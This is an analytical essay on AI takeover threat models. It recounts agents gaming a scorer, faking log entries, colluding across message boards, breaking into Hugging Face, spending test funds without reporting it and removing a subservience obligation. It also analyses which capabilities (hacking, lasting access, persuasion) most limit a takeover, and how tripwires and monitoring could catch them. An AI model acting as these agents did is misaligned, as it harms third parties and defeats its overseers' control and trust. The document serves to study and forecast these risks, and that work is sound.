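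Defenders of the scenario reply that the diamondoid machines are only an example. They think designed molecular systems could be much stronger than living cells and store more energy, so a superintelligence would have at least this option and probably better ones. Such systems may be physically possible, but a takeover scenario also requires someone to build the first machine. If the AI had to run experiments to do this, it would need the equipment, materials and probably people that it was trying to do without.

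Another common reply to practical obstacles is that an AI could run many attempts in parallel. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance that at least one worked. But failures can alert people. If each attempt also had a 10% chance of getting the AI shut down for good, its chance of succeeding before that happened would be 0.01 / 0.11, or about 9%, however many attempts it planned. If the chance of shutdown were only 0.5% per attempt, its chance of succeeding first would be about 67%. Repeated attempts therefore help most with steps where failures are unlikely to be noticed, such as searching for software flaws on the AI's own machines, and least with steps that involve police, banks or strangers.

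### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI may transform society but reject the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They also distinguish capability from power. For example, a model may be able to plan shipping routes, but it has no power over ships until a company lets it give orders.

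Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change divides progress into three stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations adopt those products. In his slides on the thesis, Narayanan stresses the large gap between a model and a useful product. He and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical work to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit how fast it can be adopted. If they are right, scenarios that depend on people granting authority to AI, such as Christiano's from 2023, couldn't happen soon.

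*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* compares its thesis with *AI 2027*. The two disagree as much about institutions as about technology. In *AI 2027*, fear of China shortens the usual delays, but real officials might hesitate to trust a system that a rival could have tampered with.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it expects their predictions about forecasting and persuasion to prove false. The persuasion experiments described earlier give some support to the reply, although better persuasion need not make governments much quicker to grant AI authority.

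Narayanan and Kapoor revised parts of their view in September 2026, after that summer's incidents, which they read largely as security failures. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing models before wide deployment, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, because they had underplayed how unevenly AI abilities develop.

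The admission about development does the most to weaken the thesis as an argument against takeover. Slow adoption by hospitals and ports does not protect against an AI that escapes while its developer is still testing it. In Christiano's 2026 scenario, the AI needs authority inside only one company, and that company may adopt its own systems faster than anyone else.

Hacking also avoids many of the delays that affect other uses of AI. An agent can attack a computer by itself, without a customer buying a product or a regulator approving it. Some human institutions still get in the way. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that for most cybercriminals the difficult part is turning a break-in into money. An AI that wanted stolen funds would face the same problem, but one that only wanted computing power could use the machines it had broken into.

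They still think that misbehaviour will tend to become visible before it can do severe harm, and that defences should target particular risks. The protection this early warning gives depends on how people respond to it.

### What governments could do in response

A government would have to work out what was happening before it could respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was responsible was a key need, partly because the answer would shape how other countries responded. Many participants judged the existing means of doing so insufficient.

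An attack by AI agents might at first look like the work of a hostile state or a criminal group. If officials blamed another country, they might lose the cooperation they needed to shut the agents down. An AI could gain time this way without planning to, because people find familiar explanations more believable.

The strongest technical responses would also do great damage. In a separate assessment, Vermeer found that shutting down the internet would be very difficult, would disrupt essential services and probably wouldn't be fully effective. He found that using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to damage electronics would have uncertain effects on the AI, could wreck essential infrastructure and might lead to nuclear war.

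The human response is a strong obstacle at the start of a scenario, when people have better options. If rogue agents were running in one company's data centre, for example, its staff could cut the power to that building. The obstacle is much weaker after an AI has spread or become essential.

### Which obstacles last

| Obstacle | How long it lasts | Does it prevent extinction? | Does it prevent takeover? |
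|---|---|---|---|
| People are numerous and live everywhere | As long as they do | It makes it much harder | Hardly |
| AI needs human maintainers | Until machines can replace them | Yes, if the AI needs to survive | No, if people keep working |
| Practical work is hard to learn from instructions | Until the AI has skilled helpers or capable robots | It delays it | It delays some routes |
| Large industrial projects are hard to hide | As long as people monitor them | It blocks some routes | It blocks some routes |
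| Organisations adopt AI slowly | Years or decades, with exceptions | It delays some routes | It delays routes that need granted authority |
| People can disconnect an AI | Until it has spread or they depend on it | Yes, if they act early | Yes, if they act early |

Of these obstacles, only the number and spread of people looks close to permanent, and it matters mainly for extinction. The need for human maintainers is a firm barrier today to an AI that wants to survive without humanity. An AI indifferent to its own survival could ignore that barrier, but in RAND's scenarios it would still have to keep operating long enough to find the last survivors.

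Some physical limits will never disappear, but they only cause delay. Concrete takes time to set and experiments take time to run, however intelligent the planner is. An AI might need fewer experiments than people do, or run many at once, but it couldn't reduce the time to zero.

A delay protects people only if they use it to respond. Seven years of building robots would give governments plenty of warning in principle, since nobody could hide 100 million of them. But the robots might be useful and very profitable throughout those years, in which case people would have little immediate reason to stop building them.

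## What AI agents did in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. This attack and several smaller incidents that year let analysts compare the subtasks in their scenarios with what agents have done to real organisations.

### The attack on Hugging Face

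Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outside researchers found in six days of examining the agents' records at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

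The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken in the intended way, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 95% of those that took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

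On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to post a request for help where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that a scorer would check their records and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so they could have passed days earlier by handing in their flags.

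An agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face on 10 July. Early the next day it extracted files from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own code there. As news of these successes spread, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The company reported that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym or a similar test.

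The attack lost most of its force early on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. When it announced the break-in three days later, it still didn't know whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI didn't know either until 19 July, six days after the lockout, when an alert about unusual activity in its own systems started an investigation that led to Hugging Face a day later. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

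### How the agents worked together

Coordination barely appears in the published capability lists, but it made a great difference here. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent with a much larger computing budget arrived. It took over the first agent's notes and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled, nine had done work that could be traced to the new agent. Some agents acted as recruiters, persuading others that were almost out of budget to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but help the group.

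Wijk and colleagues judge that the group of agents achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a very long time. The agents were still far from fully coordinated, since they duplicated work, ignored requests to pause and sometimes impersonated one another.

The agents also didn't all agree to take part. OpenAI quotes agents that read the messages, called the attack unethical and left. Another wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm, but carried on after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. This is mixed evidence about Karnofsky's scenario, which needs huge numbers of copies to turn against people together. Copies of the same model made different choices, but over 90% of the agents active at the height of the attack joined in. That figure excludes agents that had already left or never found the message board.

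The agents kept the work going without copying their own weights. OpenAI was already running thousands of them, and their notes let one agent continue where another had stopped. Agents had begun leaving each other messages during training in May. OpenAI erased them in early July while dealing with an outage, but agents set up new message boards on 8 July. A task tree that makes self-replication the only way for an AI to keep operating would leave out this route.

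Deception played a smaller part. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% of the records contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. When agents gave a reason for wanting to change their records, it was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. The same technique could still mislead a person who relied on the records.

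### Other incidents

The problem affected Anthropic as well as OpenAI. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that month that malicious software published by one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 122 runs in which agents had access to the live internet. The agents took some unauthorised actions, and an attempt to pressure a software maintainer failed.

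In September, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents had used the wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it hadn't disclosed the episode.

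OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a new framework that month. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, covers the first six. Four more followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. Three other cases are useful for comparison:

- On 20 September an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours.
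- An agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*.
- On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

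The table compares six of the incidents with seven takeover subtasks. "Not seen" means the published accounts discussed here don't describe the subtask, though it may still have happened.

| Subtask | Hugging Face | Wiki | Anthropic's three breaches | Outside chatbot | Test wallet | Email scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned access | Observed | Observed | Observed | Observed | Observed | Attempted |
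| Coordination | Observed | Observed | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
| Deception | Attempted | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Observed | Attempted |
| Obtaining resources | Observed | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Observed | Not seen |
| Lasting operation | Observed | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
| Political influence | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
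| Physical action | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |

Some of these labels fit only loosely. The email scripts count as an attempt although the agent never ran them. The agent with the test wallet may have left out the spending by mistake. At Hugging Face, the resources were login credentials and access to other companies' machines, not money. "Lasting" there means several days.

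The last two rows are empty, but this is weak evidence about whether agents could influence politics or control machinery, because an agent trying to pass a hacking test has no reason to do either. The agents at Hugging Face asked the owners of some private datasets for access, and a few got it. When one agent proposed sending a polite email to another owner, a second agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. The accounts describe very little persuasion of humans, and the nearest case of an agent putting pressure on a person is that of the software maintainer in the UK tests.

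### A small takeover attempt or a security failure

Christiano considers the Hugging Face attack close to a small takeover attempt. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his Hinton Lectures, the main differences were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The comparison fits the order of events fairly well. Agents got around their isolation, began working together, broke into another company and then gained control of machines belonging to their developer. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he describes the harm from this and similar incidents as "very small-scale" but says that much more powerful systems might do irreversible harm.

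The agents' response to resistance suggests that the two missing elements matter a great deal to a takeover. After Hugging Face cut off access, one agent decided that the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover. Another told the group that this line of attack no longer worked. The agent that had handed out so many assignments seems to have lost interest once the search turned up nothing that would help with its task. An AI that wanted power for a longer-term purpose would have had good reason to keep the access it had gained.

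But OpenAI found that some other agents stopped looking for what would help them pass the test and started collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Arguments that AI could try to take over predict something like this, because access is useful for almost any goal. The behavior lasted only days, however, and the group's goal was still to beat the test. In one of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". This comes closer to treating human control as an obstacle, but a single act is weak evidence of a lasting aim.

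Narayanan and Kapoor read the incidents mainly as security failures. In their September essay for AI as Normal Technology, they argue that control methods known at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that companies would probably do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment. They also point out that people noticed these agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces.

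The point about harm is strong. The point about hiding is weaker because the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer, so their failure to hide from people doesn't show how well they could have done it. Competent concealment is also less likely to become public. Even when people noticed what agents were doing, they didn't respond quickly. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission.

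Many security practitioners go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and blame the companies for neglecting basic precautions. They don't think the attack showed a new level of AI hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports the charge of neglect, reporting that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim that the agents' ability was nothing new is less convincing, because they found and combined previously unknown software flaws.

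Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that people who play down the event as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point. But the attack needed both a bad motive and weak security, which a fault tree would show as an AND gate, so fixing either one might have prevented it. The dispute is about which fix will keep working. Better isolation works only until agents can defeat it, while better training might last longer if developers knew how to make it reliable.

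The event was clearly a loss of control under the European code's broad definition, but not under the definition in the first *International AI Safety Report*, because people regained control within days. Hindustan Times quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure, while OpenAI describes administrator access to one research cluster.

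### How far the incidents can be trusted as evidence

The public record covers only some of the known cases. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK notes that this doesn't mean 80 attacks succeeded. No court has tested the claims. OpenAI's spokesperson replied, in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. If so, the table may include so many OpenAI cases because outside critics and investigators have forced more of them into the open, not because OpenAI's models behave worse than other labs' models.

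Any count of incidents leaves out those that no one has noticed. OpenAI rated two of the four incidents it disclosed in October "critical", yet both took months to discover or disclose, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The wiki posts became public only because outsiders found them.

Even the independent investigation depended on OpenAI, which set the dates, agreed the list of questions and could redact private information. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They warn that Sol made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and might have misled them without their noticing.

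The test conditions also made misbehaviour more likely. The agents had impossible tasks, large computing budgets and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. Rare behaviour can still matter at scale. If one run in ten went wrong under test conditions, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 1,000 bad runs in every million. Ordinary users seldom set impossible hacking tasks, so the true number could be much lower.

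Future incidents may be harder to interpret. Most of what investigators know about the agents' aims comes from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

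The investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, or how training produced their behaviour. Both questions bear directly on the two elements Christiano says were missing. In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators deeper access to its models and training data. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

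## Which capability limits a takeover

The limiting capability in a takeover scenario is the one that would most raise the chance of success if it improved and everything else stayed the same. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could hack and coordinate, but they had no lasting aim of taking over, so better hacking alone might have brought them little closer to a takeover.

The skill that limits a takeover need not be the rarest or the last to arrive. Very few AIs might be able to win a government's trust, but that matters little if an AI can take over without it. Suppose AI systems learn to obtain resources next year, to hack the year after, and to gain institutional authority ten years later. In the worked tree, the route through resources and hacking opens in two years, regardless of progress on the other route. Even a skill that every scenario needs may not be the limit. Uuk and colleagues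 call autonomy a necessary condition for loss of control, but once AI systems have enough of it, more adds little.

### Measuring importance

Engineers compare the parts of a fault tree using a standard measure that Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969. The Birnbaum importance of a component event is how much the probability of the top event increases when the component event goes from impossible to certain.

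In the worked tree, the probability of takeover is 0.324 if hacking (C) is certain to succeed. If hacking is impossible, only the route through persuasion and authority remains, and the probability is 0.06. The importance of hacking is the difference, 0.264.

Rausand's *Component Importance* explains that this is also the probability that the other events turn out so that this one decides the result. Hacking decides the result if the AI has lasting goals and access (0.5) and resources (0.6), and the other route fails (0.88). Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.264 again.

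The last column below adds AI research ability (F) as a second way to get resources, hacking and persuasion.

| Event | Probability | Importance | Fall in takeover risk if impossible | Rise in takeover risk if certain | Importance with F added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lasting goals and access | 0.5 | 0.384 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.569 |
| C: hacking | 0.5 | 0.264 | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.185 |
| B: resources | 0.6 | 0.220 | 0.132 | 0.088 | 0.154 |
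| E: institutional authority | 0.3 | 0.140 | 0.042 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| D: persuasion | 0.4 | 0.105 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.074 |
| F: AI research ability | 0.3 | – | – | – | 0.308 |

A ranks first because every path requires it, but it depends on motive and what people allow as well as skill. Among the skills in the original tree, hacking limits a takeover most. Institutional authority has the lowest probability but ranks fourth because it belongs to the weaker route.

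Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, note that Birnbaum's measure ignores the event's own probability, which some may see as a weakness. The two middle columns include that probability. A defender wants to know how much risk would disappear if an event became impossible. Blocking hacking would remove as much risk as blocking resources, because either one closes route 1. For a forecaster, who wants to know how much risk an improvement could add, authority moves ahead of resources because it has more room to improve.

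Research ability has an importance of 0.308, higher than any other skill. It also makes A more important, because an AI with lasting goals and access now has more ways to succeed. The importance of the other four events falls by 30%, because in 30% of cases the AI can do the research and its original skills no longer matter.

### Why the ranking is fragile

The less likely of two events is more important when an AND gate joins them, and the more likely one is more important when an OR gate does. Changing a single gate can therefore change which capability limits a takeover. For example, if route 2 also required resources, the importance of resources would rise to 0.280, above that of hacking.

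A change in one starting probability can have the same effect. If the chance of successful persuasion rose from 0.4 to 0.9, the importance of institutional authority would rise to 0.315 and the importance of hacking would fall to 0.219. Two analysts who disagree about how persuasive AI already is can therefore disagree about which capability limits a takeover, even if they agree on the rest of the tree.

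A more basic problem is that the usual definition assumes independent events, as Rausand warns, but a new model is often better at many things at once. In the earlier version of the tree, where the AI was equally likely to be generally competent or not, competence raised the probability of takeover from 0.01 to 0.65. That difference of 0.64 is larger than any importance in the table, so how fast skills improve together may matter more than which one is the limit.

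Haugen and Rausand suggest using rough first guesses to calculate how important each event is, then spending most of the effort on better data for the most important ones. In a takeover analysis, that could mean paying for a month-long test of whether an AI can keep its access before paying for another opinion survey.

### Six candidates

Nobody has calculated these figures from real data, so the case for each candidate rests on argument and scattered tests.

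**Reliability over long chains.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., February 2026) said that agents consistently failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. It judged that using several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in the real world, was beyond then-current systems. Later evidence weakens that judgment. In July, agents kept the Hugging Face attack going for days by leaving notes for one another, and in November's game-building tests, agents stayed on task through about a thousand model calls. But neither case required months of work against determined opponents. Reliability is therefore more likely to be the limiting capability in scenarios that depend on one long plan than in those where thousands of copies can try again.

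**Strategic planning.** Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish solving technical problems from acting well when others respond, which requires anticipating their responses, allocating resources and revising plans. They argue that anyone who describes an AI successfully adapting to human opposition must explain why it would have these abilities. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives a reason to expect these abilities to arrive late. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy worked, so developers can't easily score a model's attempts in training. Christiano, however, expects a superintelligence to learn quickly from real experience. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that an AI's error can have huge consequences even if the AI doesn't plan against people, though such an error need not amount to a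 takeover.

**AI research** may be the limiting capability because an AI that could do it could develop the others. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) estimates that the top research teams had at most a few hundred people each, and that an AI able to replace them could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled makes this more plausible. But *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises Ord's view that coding may not be the bottleneck, since researchers also have to choose experiments and recognise important conceptual problems. If he is right, research judgement is the limit, and it could remain so even if a model wrote nearly all of a company's code.

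**Persuasion.** RAND lists the ability to persuade or deceive as one of its four requirements for extinction, and Karnofsky worries that a rogue AI could talk a company's employees into bypassing its safeguards. AI already beats elite debaters by text, so that kind of persuasion is probably no longer the limit. But Toner notes that an AI that can build a relationship with one person by text may still be unable to manage a video call full of people with conflicting interests, or to earn a supplier's trust over years. Recruiting accomplices looks more like these harder tasks. However, the agents at Hugging Face got a long way with almost no persuasion of humans.

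**Physical action.** Physical action is a limit on extinction because RAND requires that the AI be able to keep operating without human maintainers. Toner adds that some physical work is hard to learn from a distance. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, finds that they don't quite work, and builds others. An experienced colleague could advise him by video, but only by drawing on decades of hands-on work. Robots can already do some other research, such as mixing and testing new materials. Physical action is a weaker candidate for the capability that limits a takeover, because an AI that leaves people alive can pay them to do the work.

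**Lasting access.** Bengio and colleagues judged that there was a large gap between laboratory demonstrations and a robust ability to persist. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, models were better at obtaining computing power than at keeping it. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that inclination may also have been a limit. Their models noticed monitoring more than they acted on it, and because the overall score is the product of its factors, raising the lowest one adds most. The main evidence against lasting access as a limit is that people may supply it. OpenAI's own computers kept the Hugging Face agents running, and in the freight story the ports need the agent too much to switch it off.

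For an AI acting against its owners' wishes today, lasting access is more likely to be the limiting capability than persuasion or physical action, because people can do an AI's physical work for it but may stop running an AI they distrust. This argument is much weaker for an AI that people don't distrust.

### How the limit moves

A skill becomes less important when another can do the same job. If the AI in the worked tree also had an independent 50% chance of bribing an administrator to let it in, the importance of hacking would halve, to 0.132, and a model's poor hacking score would be much less reassuring.

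Uneven progress makes it harder to predict which limit will give way next. Researchers call AI abilities "jagged" because models do well at some tasks and badly at others that seem equally hard to people. Toner gives four reasons why this may continue:

- Some results are easier to check than others.
- Some jobs come with all the necessary information in writing, while others depend on knowing whom to ask.
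- Some settings contain people who are trying to make the AI fail.
- Some work is physical.

Hacking does well on the first two, since code is text and an attack either works or doesn't. Gaining institutional authority does badly on both. Toner therefore recommends watching the order in which abilities arrive and the gaps between them. She notes that many people expect automated AI research to fill the gaps, and she doesn't rule this out.

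Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that, if progress stays uneven, the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. Such a system could do great harm without being able to take over. In the worked tree, an AI that always succeeded at hacking but had a 10% chance of success at each of resources, persuasion and authority would have about a 5% chance of takeover.

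AI systems improved at hacking quickly enough to show that the limits on a takeover can change. The Gemini model that Google DeepMind tested in early 2025 solved only 11 of 50 challenges. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had combined previously unknown flaws to break into another company. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* named Claude Mythos as an example of a system that people should monitor continuously, because it might power fully autonomous cyber agents. In their September essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor called it plausible, but not certain, that better agents would upset the balance between attack and defence.

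If these advances raise the AI's chance of successful hacking in the tree from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability of takeover rises from 0.19 to 0.30, and the importance of resources rises from 0.220 to 0.396. Hacking still has an importance of 0.264, but perfecting it would now add less than 0.03 to the risk, so resources have become the limiting capability. A company that monitored only hacking would miss the advances that could now raise the risk most. Hacking could become the limiting capability again if defenders used AI to find and repair flaws faster.

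### Canaries and tripwires

If the limit can move, people need warning before it does. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose looking for milestones that open the way to many others. They call these "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask experts for milestones on the way to some major change. The questions should draw on what each expert knows, so a machine-learning researcher describes the limits of current methods and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack.
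2. Have the experts draw a map in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second.
3. Choose the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that has no way around it.

In the worked tree, research ability would qualify by its number of arrows, which lead to resources, hacking and persuasion. Lasting goals and access would qualify as a bottleneck. Counting arrows is easier than estimating probabilities, but it can mislead, because a milestone with five arrows matters little if there is an easier way to reach each of the five things they lead to.

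Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed 25 experts to try the method on AI that performs at the level of an average adult on economically relevant thinking tasks. They identified three possible canaries: representing inputs as separate, abstract parts that can be recombined; flexible memory; and reasoning about things the system can't see, such as intentions. They drew the map themselves, so they call it far from definitive. The map is also hard to turn into tests. They placed grammar and mathematical reasoning downstream of the first canary, and AI systems are now good at both, but we can't infer from this when, or even whether, they acquired the underlying ability.

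They acknowledge that a map of milestones could help researchers reach them sooner. They would accept some false alarms to avoid missing a real one. They also acknowledge that a canary is useful only if it appears some time before the development it warns of. A good canary is therefore often a different capability from the limiting one. If the limiting capability is the last one missing, its arrival may leave no time to respond.

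Karnofsky's "tripwires" connect a warning to a response. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the approach: choose a capability in advance, and require stronger safeguards once a model has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model. Karnofsky gives five criteria for a good tripwire:

- It belongs to a plausible account of how harm could happen.
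- Reducing the risk could require difficult safeguards, since people can simply adopt easy ones early.
- Without those safeguards, there is a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- Its description can guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that developers could in principle run and base key decisions on.
- It might arrive fairly soon.

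A model that passes a limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, but nobody would have a practical way to show that it does. Karnofsky says developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability. Cheaper, more practical tests are useful if a model would have to pass them before it could pass the limit eval.

His six candidates are two levels of help with chemical or biological weapons, two kinds of cyber capability, much cheaper persuasion, and automated or greatly accelerated AI research. In 2024 he thought the case that cyber capabilities could cause very high damage was probably weaker than the case for some of the others. AI may already be close to the persuasion tripwire, because conversations with it change opinions more than canvassers do and probably cost far less, though most of the effect fades within months.

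Most of these tripwires concern people misusing AI, so they are an incomplete guide to takeover. Karnofsky leaves planning, coordination and evading oversight for later work. He treats the ability to do AI research partly as an early sign of other abilities, because developers are trying to automate this research, its experiments give quick results and little of the work is physical.

Anthropic's 2026 threshold for AI research has the same two parts as his, automation and acceleration. He developed his list in discussions with people at several companies, so the match doesn't show that Anthropic copied him. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

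*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) starts from a rule that international scientists proposed in 2024: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper proposes four minimum safeguards and says that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A company could cross Karnofsky's tripwire without breaking this rule if people approved and helped with every improvement, while an AI far too weak to reach the tripwire would break the rule if it secretly retrained itself.
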